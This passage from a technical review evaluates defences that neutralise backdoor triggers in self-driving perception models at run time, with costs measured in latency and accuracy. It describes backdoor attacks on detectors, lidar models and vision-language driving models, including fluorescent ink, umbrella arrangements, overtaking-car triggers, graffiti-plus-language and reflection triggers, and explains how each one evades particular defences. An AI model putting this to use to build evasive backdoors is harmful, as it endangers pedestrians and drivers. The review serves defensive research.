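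Two further tests on COCO with YOLO show where voting fails. When Zeng and colleagues skipped the restoration step, 94.5% of disappearance attacks succeeded, even though blur alone had reduced this to 34.5%. Most other kinds of damage left the trigger working, so too few versions showed the person. When they restored all 45 versions but picked one at random instead of voting, 38.4% of attacks succeeded. The average target was visible in about 28 versions, far more than the ten required. If the failures had been spread evenly, voting would have recovered almost everyone, but 25.4% of attacks still succeeded with voting. Some people must have stayed hidden in nearly every version, and adding more versions of the same kind would probably not help them.

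A lower threshold might recover a few more pedestrians but also produce more false detections. For a car in a town, that could be worthwhile, because braking unnecessarily is usually less dangerous than failing to brake for a pedestrian. Zeng and colleagues report results only for a threshold of ten.

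## Triggers and driving systems that the tests leave out

Every method described so far exploits some weakness in the trigger, but the attacker chooses the trigger and can look for one without that weakness.

| Method | What the trigger has to be like |
|---|---|
| Februus | Concentrated in one place, where the heatmap peaks |
| BDMAE | Confined to a small area and unrelated to its surroundings |
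| ZIP, SampDetox, BDFirewall | Fragile under blur or noise, or unlike ordinary picture content |
| ODPure | Destroyed by most kinds of damage to the picture |
| FIRE | Noticed by a separate detector, and similar in its effect on different pictures |

The trigger also has to be in the camera picture that the method is processing. Large stickers, class-specific backdoors and plain white squares have already caused problems for the neutralisers, and other researchers have built attacks that go beyond these. Few of them tested a run-time defence, so we mostly have to infer how well the neutralisers would perform from the way they work.

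### Ink that shows only under a lamp

A sticker on a stop sign stays visible until somebody removes it. *FRBAT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026) instead uses fluorescent ink, which is transparent in ordinary light and glows bright green under an ultraviolet lamp. The attacker paints a patch on the sign in advance and switches on the lamp when the target car approaches.

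In digital tests with a patch covering 5% of the picture, the attack succeeded about 97% of the time on German, Belgian and Chinese signs. Physical tests used a real sign, painted and lit with a 120-watt lamp. In daylight, the attack worked at least 90% of the time from 1 or 2 metres, but from 3 metres the pattern was no longer clearly visible. At night, it still worked between 50% and 100% of the time from 4 metres, depending on the angle. The limit seems to be how much ultraviolet light reaches the ink, so the attacker would have to stand near the sign or hide a lamp there. These tests don't show whether a car's camera would pick up the glow from 50 metres away.

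Wu and colleagues tried seven defences, all of which inspect or repair the model. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign every picture to one class, did not detect the backdoor on any of the three datasets. The success of the repairs varied by dataset. FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning, reduced attack success on German signs from 94.5% to 0.5%, but on Belgian signs only from 95.3% to 93.9%. Pruning worked on Belgian and Chinese signs but not on German ones.

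A run-time neutraliser might do better. The ink fools a person who inspects the sign, but the neutraliser only has to handle pictures taken while the lamp is on, which contain a compact green patch. Februus and BDMAE look for such patches, and this one, at 5% of the picture, is well below the 14% at which Februus began to lose accuracy on German signs. The patch also appears suddenly, so a car could compare the sign with earlier frames, although none of the methods above does so.

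### Ordinary objects in a certain arrangement

A trigger can be an ordinary sight. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) made an object detector misbehave whenever a person held an umbrella overhead. The trigger depends only on the positions of the two bounding boxes. The top of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the umbrella's box must extend further on both sides. COCO's training set already contained 1,779 images with such a pair (1.5% of the total), so the attacker only had to change their labels and didn't edit any pictures. A contractor who only draws boxes could therefore carry out the attack.

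The group filmed nine videos with a phone. In six of them, a person stayed under the umbrella at distances of up to 17 metres, in light ranging from indoor to strong sun. Two versions of YOLO detected a stop sign instead of the person, or failed to detect the person, in about 99% of frames. In the other three videos, the umbrella moved and the people and umbrellas changed, and the attacks succeeded 95% to 98% of the time. When the arrangement didn't meet the condition, the backdoor activated by mistake in 0.5% to 3.9% of frames on average.

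On COCO's 5,000 validation pictures, mAP fell by at most 0.9 points. About 75 of those pictures presumably also show a person under an umbrella, so this is another case in which missing people barely lower mAP.

Detector Cleanse flagged 5 of 30 mislabelling attacks and 1 of 30 disappearance attacks. Grad-CAM didn't reveal the trigger either. Its heatmaps spread naturally over the person and the umbrella when people were mislabelled, and no region stood out when people went undetected, so Februus would have nothing suspicious to cut out.

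Methods that clean the whole picture have a different problem, because the better they restore the scene, the more faithfully they restore the trigger. A diffusion model has learned what a person with an umbrella looks like and can easily redraw one. For this reason, SampDetox did poorly against a trigger made of natural images.

Zhao and colleagues think Detector Cleanse fails because the features it overlays on the picture break up the triggering arrangement, so the model behaves normally during the test. The same effect could help neutralise the backdoor. Covering the umbrella should make the model detect the person again, so a defence that ran the model on several partly masked copies of the picture and pooled the boxes might work. It would have to cope with masks that hide other pedestrians.

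### Triggers made of movement

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses the paths of other cars as the trigger. In one version, two cars overtake the victim car at the same moment, which makes it suddenly turn left or brake. Each frame shows only ordinary traffic, so a method that cleans frames one at a time has nothing to remove. A method that worked on video would have to change where the other cars appear to be going, and the victim needs that information to drive.

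The tests ran in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, in a closed loop, which means that the car's own actions affect what it encounters next. The driving agent had learned from recorded drives, 10% of them poisoned. It received its speed, its heading and lidar-based information about its surroundings, but no camera pictures. The group counted the share of 100 runs in which the car failed to reach its destination. They also tried smoothing the recorded paths before training:

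| Task | Sudden braking, no defence | Sudden braking, smoothing | Left turn, no defence | Left turn, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 21% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 100% | 24% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard | 100% | 31% | 100% | 100% |

An agent without a backdoor failed in 0%, 23% and 18% of runs, so many of the failures that remained after smoothing on the two harder tasks may not have been caused by the backdoor. Smoothing prevented no failures against the left turn. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because a turn combines steering and speed in a more complicated way. A second defence, DP-SGD, limits how much any single example can influence training, but every run with it still failed.

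Both defences act during training, so neither neutralises triggers at run time. Smoothing the paths that the car observes on the road probably wouldn't help much, because the smoothed paths would still show two cars overtaking.

A related attack, *BadDreamer* (2026), poisons a video world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. When the trigger appears, the model predicts a clear road. The module that chooses the car's path then plans no evasive manoeuvre, although the attacker did not alter that module's training labels. Reading the current frame correctly would not be enough to prevent this.

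### Lidar

Lidar can be used to check a camera model whose output is in doubt, but an attacker can also put a backdoor into a lidar model. *MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) describes an attack whose trigger is a dense, ball-shaped cluster of points on a pedestrian or cyclist. Parsons and Li added the cluster to cars in just 16 of 3,260 training scans and left all the labels correct. The trained detector classified 63% of triggered pedestrians and 83% of triggered cyclists as cars, and it failed to detect nearly all the others, about a quarter of all targets. A vehicle would probably still brake for a person classified as a car, but not for one it failed to detect.

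These results come from recorded scans with points added digitally. A ball of a thousand extra points might also disrupt a detector that has no backdoor, so the backdoor may not have caused all of the disruption.

Parsons and Li tested no defences, but they discuss what a run-time purifier would need. Existing methods for cleaning lidar data remove stray points, thin out the cloud or rotate it. A distant pedestrian consists of only a few points, and aggressive cleaning would delete those too, so the defence would endanger pedestrians just as the attack does. Most of these methods are also designed for a single object of a few thousand points, while a driving scene has around 100,000. An attacker who computes the shape of the trigger cluster can also choose one that looks like ordinary scenery. A useful purifier would have to suppress the trigger while keeping the sparse points of small, distant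 objects, even against an attacker who knows how it works.

Lidar triggers can also be physical objects. *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses titanium dioxide as the trigger material because it reflects laser light well from many angles and withstands dust and rain. The attack makes the detector draw a box that is too small, or no box at all, and it succeeded 93.5% of the time on data collected outdoors. It also worked on models that combine lidar with a camera, so adding a second sensor doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

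### Cars that ask a language model

Some experimental driving systems show camera pictures to a vision-language model and ask it what to do. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attack on these systems that used everyday objects as triggers. On 100 real photographs of people holding a red balloon, the backdoored model recommended sudden acceleration 92% of the time. The success rate was also 92% for a football, tested on 25 photographs, and 65% for a traffic cone. The model gave only written advice, and no car acted on it.

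Ni and colleagues tried only one defence, further training. With a football as the trigger, training on 3,000 clean pictures brought attack success close to zero, but they consider this about as much work as fine-tuning a clean model in the first place. At run time, cutting a balloon trigger out of the picture would do little harm, but BDMAE looks for things that don't fit their surroundings, so it might miss a balloon in a child's hand. CleanSight, which acts on the model's attention, might work better.

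A trigger can also be partly outside the picture. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, combined graffiti on a wall with a question in an unexpected language, for example Chinese instead of English. They also built versions with only one of the two triggers. These are the attack success rates, averaged over three amounts of poisoned data:

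| Trigger | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti and language | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Language only | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Graffiti only | 30.0% | 11.7% |

The individual results behind these averages are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that each setting had only about 20 triggered tests, so small differences mean little. An image generator added the graffiti to existing pictures.

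According to Wang and colleagues, the combined backdoor needs both triggers at once. If so, removing the graffiti from the picture would be enough to stop it. But an attacker would lose very little by leaving out the graffiti and relying on the question's language alone, and input purification would then have nothing to clean. The defence would have to act on the question, perhaps by translating it into English first. In many cars, though, the manufacturer's software would write the questions, and an attacker might have no way to change their language.

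### The right answer, too late

All the attacks described so far make the model give a wrong answer. The attack in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead delays a correct one. Its trigger is a faint reflection, such as that of a bicycle, laid over the front camera's picture as if on glass. The model then outputs a pointless story or a notice about a software update before it answers the question.

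The attack isn't very reliable. With 10% of the training pictures poisoned, it succeeded between 0% and 46% of the time, depending on the model, the reflection and the text. With 20%, one model gave the long answer to 61% of pictures with a car's reflection and 71% of those with a bicycle's.

Liu and colleagues measured the delay by the number of words in the model's answers. In one test, which used a motorbike's reflection, the average answer grew from 176.7 words to 228.8. Only 28% of the attacks in that test succeeded, so if the failed attacks added nothing, each successful one added about 186 words on average. A model that writes 50 words a second would need almost four more seconds to write them, and a car at 50 km/h would travel about 52 metres in that time.

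Removing the reflection with a purifier helps only if purification takes less time than the delay it removes, and if the answer still arrives before the car has to act. At 50 words a second, the normal answer takes about 3.5 seconds and the delayed one about 7.2. If purification takes 5 seconds, the normal answer arrives after about 8.5 seconds, later than with no purifier. An always-on purifier also delays the answers to all clean pictures, which the attacker couldn't do. Recovered accuracy doesn't measure these delays, because the answer is correct even under attack.

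Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring the output for unusual length or an odd opening, which should take almost no time. The system could then cut the story off after a few words. It would have detected the problem but would still have no answer, and querying the model again would probably produce the same story as long as the reflection was there. The design of the rest of the system may matter more. In the systems that Ni and colleagues describe, the language model makes high-level decisions, and a conventional planner that runs much more often turns them into steering and braking. If that planner can brake for an obstacle by itself, a late answer from the language model is less dangerous.

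### Neutralisers have yet to drive a car

Most tests of run-time neutralisers use single pictures with digital triggers. The tests with ink, umbrella videos and balloon photographs are more realistic, but they evaluated attacks and, in one case, a detector, rather than neutralisers. No one seems to have published a closed-loop test of a run-time neutraliser, in a driving simulator or on a vehicle, although one would be easy to miss in such a busy field.

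The closest work concerns robots. *TMT* (2026) reports that after "purification", backdoored robots completed their tasks 91.8% to 94.6% of the time on clean inputs, and that triggers changed this rate by at most about one percentage point. But purification appears to mean training a new model on the old one's behaviour, which repairs the model rather than neutralising triggers at run time.

Such a test could be run in MetaDrive or in CARLA, an open-source simulator whose public leaderboard scores driving agents. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) used that leaderboard to evaluate attacks on agents that had no backdoors.

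Results on single pictures may not predict what happens on a drive, partly because the trigger changes size as the car approaches. With a full-HD camera and a 60-degree field of view, a Post-it on a stop sign is two or three pixels wide at 50 metres and about 13 at 10 metres. BDMAE's tests on German signs used patches of up to 3 pixels, and Februus's test on CIFAR-10 used a patch of 8 pixels. As a car approached at 50 km/h, the trigger would pass through both sizes in under three seconds, and a neutraliser might work at one distance and fail at another. A few wrong frames in a row just before the junction could cause a crash, though a single one may do no harm.

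A closed-loop test would need a printed or physically realistic trigger, and runs with and without the trigger and the neutraliser. It could measure:

| Measurement | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Runs with a collision, a missed stop or an unfinished route | Whether the remaining errors matter |
| Distance from the sign when the right answer becomes stable | Whether the car can still stop in time |
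| Needless braking when there is no trigger | What the defence costs on ordinary drives |
| Deviation from the path of a car without a backdoor | Whether the defence makes the car hesitate or swerve |

In Chen and colleagues' tests with moving triggers, DP-SGD slightly improved the agent's average score because the car got a little further before it turned left and hit the roadside, but the number of failed runs stayed the same. Their 100 runs per setting were enough to show that a defence failed but too few to show that one is safe, since a car with a true crash rate of about 3% could complete 100 runs without crashing.

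A simulator can also pause while a slow method cleans each picture. Researchers could run each drive twice, once with time paused during cleaning and once with the real delay, to separate wrong answers from late ones. ODPure, the method of Zeng and colleagues, is among the slowest, at about 15 seconds per picture. At that speed, cleaning one minute of driving at ten frames a second would take two and a half hours, and 100 such runs would take about ten days on a single graphics card.

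## What neutralisation costs in time and accuracy

ODPure needs 15 seconds to process one picture, and a car at 50 km/h travels 208 metres in that time. The fastest neutralisers finish before the car has moved half a metre. Most of these methods also make the model misread some clean signs, and nearly all the signs a car passes are clean.

### Running times

| Method | Time per picture | Graphics card | Distance at 50 km/h |
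|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 3–5 ms | A100 | under 0.1 m |
| Februus, traffic signs | 6–8 ms | RTX 2080 | 0.1 m |
| Februus, faces | 30 ms | RTX 2080 | 0.4 m |
| FIRE | 11–27 ms | A100 | 0.2–0.4 m |
| BDFirewall | 0.12 s | not given with the times | 1.7 m |
| SampDetox | 0.40 s | not given with the times | 5.6 m |
| ZIP, in the FIRE paper | 1.4–1.5 s | A100 | 19–21 m |
| ZIP, in the BDFirewall paper | 7.5 s | not given with the times | 104 m |
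| ODPure | about 15 s | RTX 3090 | 208 m |

Doan and colleagues timed Februus, Ahlers and colleagues timed ShrinkPad and FIRE, Li and colleagues timed BDFirewall and SampDetox, and Zeng and colleagues timed ODPure. Times from different papers are hard to compare because the hardware, pictures and protected models differ. For example, ZIP took five times as long in one paper as in another. ODPure's time is for a whole scene, while the others are for a picture of one object. The A100 is a data-centre card, and a car's computer has many other tasks to run.

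Februus takes longer when it protects a larger model, because it runs that model twice for every picture. The Belgian signs and the faces both measure 224 by 224 pixels, but Februus took at most 8 milliseconds on the signs and 30 on the faces, which use a much larger network, VGG-16. A carmaker with a large model should therefore expect more than 8 milliseconds.

FIRE needs another 205 to 241 milliseconds of set-up to average the features of its clean pictures. The car can do this before it sets off. After that, FIRE's speed depends partly on the trigger, because it tries one layer after another until the label changes. On all three combinations of dataset and network, it was slowest against WaNet's warping, probably because corrections at the early layers often left the label unchanged.

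BDMAE runs a large autoencoder about 50 times per picture. If each run took 5 milliseconds and they ran one after another, processing a picture would take about a quarter of a second. CleanSight's overhead of 50% would add about 1.75 seconds to an answer that normally takes 3.5 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h would travel about another 24 metres in that added time.

### Speed-ups and what they compare

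Li and colleagues report in one place that BDFirewall is up to 111 times faster than the best earlier method, and in another that it is up to 294 times faster. Both figures come from cleaning pictures in batches. For a batch of 128, BDFirewall took 0.81 seconds and SampDetox took 238, a factor of 294. The factor of 111 appears to compare BDFirewall with ZIP at the same batch size. On a single picture, BDFirewall was only about three times as fast as SampDetox.

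The single-picture comparison matters more for a car, which reads one or two signs at a time and can't wait to collect 128 pictures. The factor of 294 is also odd, because SampDetox took 0.40 seconds for one picture but 1.9 seconds per picture in the batch, and batching normally saves time. If it had cleaned the 128 pictures one by one, it would have needed about 51 seconds, and BDFirewall would have been 63 times as fast.

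BDFirewall is still about 30 times slower than running the model without a defence, mostly because of the diffusion model in its last stage. Li and colleagues tried to speed this up with DDIM, a sampling method that needs fewer denoising steps. These are the times for a batch of 64 CIFAR-10 pictures, with accuracy averaged over seven attacks:

| Denoising steps | Time per batch | Recovered accuracy | Attack success rate |
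|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (standard version) | 0.65 s | 81.3% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.29 s | 72.6% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 0.08 s | 40.6% | 8.3% |
| None (noise only) | 0.02 s | 32.1% | 16.2% |

Cutting the steps from 20 to 5 hardly changes the attack success rate, but the model misreads nine more of every hundred triggered pictures. The accuracy loss was only 3 percentage points for a patch trigger but 20 for SIG's wave pattern, so a carmaker worried mainly about stickers could accept the faster version.

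Zeng and colleagues also hope to speed up ODPure with a diffusion model that they expect to need a tenth as many steps. That would bring the time to about 1.5 seconds if the total time fell in proportion. Until then, they recommend ODPure for checks in the cloud, cleaning datasets and safety audits after the fact. ODPure's 45 restorations don't depend on each other, so 45 graphics cards could in principle finish them in about a third of a second, but installing that many in a car would be impractical.

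### How long a car can wait

Doan and colleagues compare Februus's running time with a limit of about 100 milliseconds, which they say is the acceptable latency for self-driving systems from Google, Uber and Tesla. The figure comes from a 2018 paper by Lin and colleagues on computer hardware for autonomous driving. It applies to the whole driving system. If the car spends 80 milliseconds finding the sign, reading it and planning, 20 milliseconds remain, which is enough if Februus takes 8 milliseconds but not if it takes 30.

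For a fixed sign, 100 milliseconds is stricter than necessary. A car moving at speed $v$ that can read a sign from a distance $d$, and brakes at a rate $a$, has this much time before it must start braking to stop at the sign:

$$T = \frac{d}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

At 50 km/h and with braking of 4 m/s², the car needs 24 metres to stop. The time it has left depends heavily on when the sign becomes legible:

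| Sign legible from | Time before braking must start | Slowest method that finishes one reading |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 2.6 s | ZIP, at 1.4 s |
| 40 m | 1.1 s | SampDetox |
| 30 m | 0.4 s | SampDetox, with nothing to spare |

The car must do all its other work in the same time, so at 30 metres BDFirewall's running time is a more realistic limit than SampDetox's.

At ten frames a second, the car also photographs the sign about 26 times in those 2.6 seconds. Februus and FIRE could clean all of these frames, BDFirewall about 21, SampDetox six and ZIP one. A slow method has to skip frames. If ZIP cleaned every frame in order, it would fall another 1.3 seconds behind with each one. But the sign doesn't change, so the car can track it and use an answer from an earlier frame.

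The system can also take a vote among several readings. If each reading were right 87% of the time, about the recovered accuracy FIRE achieved on patched German signs by the tenth attack, and the errors were independent, at least two of three readings would be right 95% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, because all three pictures show the same sticker on the same sign. The earliest pictures are also the least detailed. Doan and colleagues cite a sign-recognition system in which signs measured between 13 and 250 pixels, and a method may well fail at the small end of that range.

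None of this helps with a pedestrian who steps into the road 30 metres ahead. The car has no earlier frames of the pedestrian to work on, so a defence against attacks that hide pedestrians has to be much faster than one for signs. ODPure would have to run about 150 times faster to finish within 100 milliseconds, even if the rest of the car's software took no time.

The published times are all averages, which can hide dangerous delays. Doan and colleagues call 29.86 milliseconds their worst case, but it is the average over 100 pictures on the slowest of their four tasks. If a method took 29 milliseconds on 999 pictures out of 1,000 and one second on the other, its average would still be only 30 milliseconds. At ten frames a second, a car using that method would have 36 of these one-second delays every hour and travel 14 metres during each.

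Slow cases may also be more common under attack. PatchCleanser, for example, runs the model 36 times when all the answers agree, but up to 36 more times for every mask that gives a different answer. With six such masks, it may need 252 runs. An attacker who can influence the number of disagreements can therefore influence how long the car waits. A carmaker would need to know the longest time a method can take, or set a deadline after which the car slows down without waiting for the answer.

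### When cleaning every picture pays

A neutraliser can run on every picture or only on those that a detector flags. One formula covers both designs. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that carry a trigger, $f$ the detector's false-alarm rate and $t$ the share of triggered inputs it catches. Let $A$ be clean accuracy and $B$ recovered accuracy, with a subscript 0 for the original picture and 1 for the cleaned one. The share of all signs that the car reads correctly is

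$$(1-p)\big[(1-f)A_0 + fA_1\big] + p\big[(1-t)B_0 + tB_1\big]$$

Always-on cleaning means $f = t = 1$, and no defence means $f = t = 0$. (The formula assumes that flagged pictures are no harder to read than others of the same kind.)

Always-on cleaning prevents more errors than it causes only if the share of triggered inputs is greater than

$$p^* = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{(A_0 - A_1) + (B_1 - B_0)}$$

On German signs, Februus lowered clean accuracy by 1.65 points and restored the correct label on 96.64% of triggered signs. Without a defence, the model got almost none of the triggered signs right, so $B_0$ is close to zero. The break-even share is therefore 1.65 / (1.65 + 96.64), or about 1.7%. If fewer than one sign in 60 carries a trigger, the car makes fewer mistakes without Februus.

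The same calculation for other results gives:

| Method and pictures | Loss of clean accuracy | Recovered accuracy | Break-even share of triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Februus, faces | 0.07 points | 91.8% | 0.08% |
| BDMAE, German signs with small patches | 0.1 points | 96.0% | 0.1% |
| Februus, CIFAR-10 | 0.6 points | 90.1% | 0.7% |
| Februus, Belgian signs | 1.4 points | 97.0% | 1.5% |
| Februus, German signs | 1.65 points | 96.6% | 1.7% |
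| BDFirewall, CIFAR-10, 11 attacks | 4.3 points | 82.4% | 5% |
| SemPurify, German signs, five attacks | 7.3 points | 85.8% | 8% |

The break-even share depends mostly on the loss of clean accuracy, because recovered accuracy varies much less between the methods. Halving the loss would roughly halve the break-even share, while raising recovered accuracy from 86% to 96% would lower it by only about a tenth.

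Real triggers are presumably far rarer than any of these shares. The fleet in the earlier example reads a million signs a day, ten of which carry a trigger. Running Februus on every sign would prevent about 9.7 errors a day and cause about 16,500.

### Weighing errors by harm

Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad. An attacker chooses the wrong label and the place, so a stop sign read as a speed limit at a busy junction may do far more harm than a 70 sign read as 80 on an empty road. If an error caused by the trigger does $h$ times as much harm as one caused by cleaning, the break-even share becomes

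$$p^*_h = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{(A_0 - A_1) + h\,(B_1 - B_0)}$$

For Februus on German signs, the trigger rate at which always-on cleaning breaks even falls from 1.7% when $h$ is 1 to about 0.17% when $h$ is 10 and 0.017% when $h$ is 100. If one sign in 100,000 carried a trigger, $h$ would have to exceed about 1,700 for always-on cleaning to do more good than harm.

That could be true, but it isn't obvious. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten successful attacks leads to a crash. If one in 1,000 ordinary misreadings also does, $h$ is 100 and the car is safer without always-on cleaning. If only one in 100,000 does, $h$ is 10,000 and cleaning every sign is clearly worth it. Carmakers can study how often ordinary misreadings lead to trouble, so they probably know that rate better than the rate for attacks.

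The case for cleaning is stronger when a sign appears in many frames. A sticker misleads the model in nearly every frame, so a vote across frames won't correct the error. Some of the errors Februus causes presumably affect only single frames, and a vote would remove those. But if Februus cuts the number out of a speed-limit sign in every frame, voting can't recover it.

An average share of triggers can also be misleading, because attackers don't spread their stickers evenly. A car that passes a stickered stop sign on its daily commute encounters far more triggers than the fleet average. The company could use always-on cleaning only in districts where it has found stickers.

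### Putting a detector in front

A detector that decides which pictures to clean, also called a gate, removes most of the loss on clean signs. These are the results for the same million signs, ten of them triggered, with Februus as the neutraliser:

| Design | Extra errors on clean signs | Triggered signs read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Always on | 16,500 | 9.7 of 10 |
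| Gate with 1% false alarms that catches 90% of triggers | 165 | 8.7 of 10 |
| Gate with 0.5% false alarms that catches all triggers | 83 | 9.7 of 10 |
| Gate with 0.5% false alarms that misses this kind of trigger | 83 | 0 of 10 |

The gate that catches 90% of triggers misses one attack a day that always-on cleaning would have neutralised, but it avoids more than 16,000 other errors. Always-on cleaning would be better only if an attack were at least about 17,000 times as harmful as an ordinary error.

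The last row shows what happens when the detector can't recognise a trigger, as when STRIP is used against WaNet's warping. An attacker who knows about the gate only has to evade the detector, however good the neutraliser is. Always-on cleaning avoids this weakness, although the attacker can still look for a trigger that survives the cleaning.

A gate saves hardly any time when the neutraliser is fast. STRIP's ten blends took 6.1 milliseconds, about as long as Februus needs to clean a traffic sign, and Doan and colleagues also describe the two times as comparable. SentiNet, another detector, took about 23.3 seconds where Februus took 30 milliseconds, so it would make no sense to run SentiNet first. The main reason to put a gate in front of Februus is to protect accuracy on clean signs.

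A gate reduces the average delay, and it saves much more time when the method is slow. If a detector takes 6 milliseconds and sends 1% of clean signs to ZIP, which takes 1.4 seconds, the average delay for clean signs is about 20 milliseconds. But every triggered sign that the detector catches still takes 1.4 seconds, and those are the signs the car needs the defence for. Several flagged signs at one junction would take even longer if the car had to clean them one after another.

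Cleaning also lets the company use a more sensitive detector. If every alarm stopped the car, the company would want very few false alarms. But when an alarm only sends the picture to Februus, a false alarm causes an error less than 2% of the time, so the company can accept far more of them. Suppose the company considers an attack as bad as 1,000 ordinary errors. Raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% adds 660 errors a day across the fleet, which is worthwhile if the detector then catches at least another 7% of triggers.

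This reasoning assumes that the neutraliser leaves most clean signs readable. FIRE may not, because it looks for a correction that changes the label. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, FIRE would receive about 10,000 clean signs a day from this fleet and, in the worst case, would cause about 9,700 extra errors, compared with 165 for Februus.

### When FIRE learns from false alarms

False alarms cause FIRE a further problem, because it estimates the trigger's direction from the pictures that the detector flags. Ahlers and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by mixing clean pictures into the flagged ones. These are the recovered accuracies on the tenth picture:

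| Trigger | No clean pictures | 10% clean | 20% clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 86.2% | 83.2% | 79.0% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 71.4% | 65.4% | 59.0% |
| Different for each image (input-aware) | 72.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% |
| Blended picture | 64.0% | 66.6% | 69.7% |
| Average over all seven attacks | 72.8% | 71.6% | 68.5% |

The averages fall by only 1.2 and 4.3 points, and Ahlers and colleagues conclude that FIRE copes well with realistic detector errors. The averages fall because clean pictures among the flagged ones make the correction too weak. If 20% of the flagged pictures are clean, the difference between the average flagged picture and the average clean one contains only about 80% of the trigger's effect. Accuracy rose for the blended-picture trigger, perhaps because the full correction was too strong for it.

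But in a car, clean pictures could make up far more than 20% of those the detector flags. If one sign in 100,000 carries a trigger, and the detector catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flags about 10,000 clean signs for every nine triggered ones. More than 99.9% of the flagged pictures are clean, so the difference between the average flagged picture and the average clean one contains less than a thousandth of the trigger's effect. To keep the clean share down to the 20% that Ahlers and colleagues tested, the detector could raise only about two false alarms per million clean signs.

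A company could have people check the flagged pictures and let FIRE learn only from those that show a trigger. Checking 10,000 alarms a day would be tedious but possible. The checked pictures would improve FIRE's corrections for cars that met the sticker later, but the first car would have passed the sign long before anyone looked at its picture.
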